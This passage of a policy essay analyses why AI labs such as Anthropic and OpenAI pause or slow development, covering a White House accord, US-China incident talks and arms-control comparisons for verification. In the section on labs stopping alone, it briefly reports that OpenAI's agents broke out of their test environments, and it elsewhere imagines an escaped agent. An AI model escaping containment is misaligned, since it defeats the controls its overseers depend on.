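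Gomez has a commercial interest too, since Cohere is among the companies that such rules might shut out. One way to test the suspicion is to ask which companies a proposed rule would hurt. If the law required the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei recommends for new models, it would mostly hold back the leader and give followers time to catch up. But the expensive audits he also proposes would protect the leaders, because Anthropic can afford them more easily than a start-up can.

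Whether the labs can reach an agreement also depends on what each would do if it were sure the others would hold back. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without assurance that the other would not take advantage. If assurance would be enough, they are in a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. But Martin also stresses the pressure from investors, and a lab might be tempted to keep racing even if it knew its rivals had stopped, if doing so could win it a trillion-dollar market.

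### The accord and the talks with China

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

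The accord could help with assurance if the auditors reported to all the companies, or to the public, in a form that made comparison easy. If each company chooses its own auditor and keeps the results to itself, its rivals will learn little. Meta's signature has some value given Zuckerberg's doubts, but he could sign without contradicting them because the accord's main provisions, as reported, concern how companies supervise their work rather than how fast they do it. Two months later, OpenAI still complained that it could not tell whether other labs kept to comparable standards.

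Four days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue about superintelligence. The next exchange was due by November. The two governments used different names for the talks, which China called a dialogue on AI.

A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, such as an escaped AI agent that looks like a foreign attack, but it does not show that either side is holding back. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting nuclear weapons and 24 years before the INF Treaty. In a footnote on 30 November, Amodei praised the AI hotline and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation, but mentioned no agreement on the pace of AI development.

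The Institute for Progress (IFP) had proposed in August that the two countries use such talks more ambitiously, to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. Preparing for verification early makes sense even if neither government wants a pause yet, because the superpowers took decades to learn how to check each other's weapons.

Amodei thinks the easiest agreement to reach would be a ban on plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, followed by an agreement to test models before release. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder, and a pause would be hardest. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other, and argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little advantage.

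The easiest agreements to reach may not be the easiest to verify. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. A secret group can misuse an AI model with very little equipment, but training a frontier model requires a large data centre. If inspectors could monitor computing power, a limit on the pace of AI development might be easier to verify than a ban on misuse, though harder to negotiate.

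Amodei also wants to keep restricting chip sales to China while asking it to cooperate. The restrictions would preserve the American lead, which makes it safer for American labs to slow down. But China's leaders may see them as an attempt to make the lead permanent. They would have a stronger reason to cooperate if they could expect something in return, such as more access to chips for as long as inspectors could see how China used them.

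### Stopping alone

Labs paused several times in 2026 without waiting for a competitor, which shows that Gao's claim was too strong. Anthropic's pledge in June applied only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches, but the November delay had no such condition.

OpenAI seems to have stopped in spite of its rivals. Its own agents had just broken out of their test environments, and the danger outweighed the fear of falling behind, at least for a few weeks. The evidence on Anthropic's motives is more mixed. Protecting a model's weights makes it harder for criminals to misuse them, but it also prevents a competitor or a foreign government from stealing the model. A company that cared only about beating China could have delayed training to prevent that theft.

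Rivalry can also encourage restraint. Amodei says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies usually then take more interest in the practice. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, made within hours of Anthropic's, fits this account. But Amodei acknowledges that a lab has more of this influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore pushing its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

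All these pauses were also short. OpenAI's lasted weeks, and Anthropic's delay has lasted six weeks so far, compared with leads of a few months. Even after holding Mythos back for about four months, Anthropic had not clearly lost first place. A lab can pause alone and stay ahead if it resumes before its rivals overtake it, so these cases are little evidence of whether any lab would hold back for a year. The most advanced AI also kept improving despite the pauses. Less than two months after Amodei's first essay, METR found that Anthropic's progress was accelerating.

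Stronger evidence would come from a lab that continued a pause after a competitor had overtaken it. Labs could also make their pauses easier to believe by giving evaluators the dates of planned training runs and records of their chip use, and by letting them publish their findings without permission. Promises with exceptions are the hardest to check. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, staff may still use a new model for safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

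Amodei does not expect voluntary measures to be enough, and wrote that the only way to get most companies to comply was "to enshrine it in law". He has also promised to extend Anthropic's delay if its safeguards are not ready in January. If OpenAI or Google is ahead by then, that decision will test Anthropic's restraint better than the first six weeks did.
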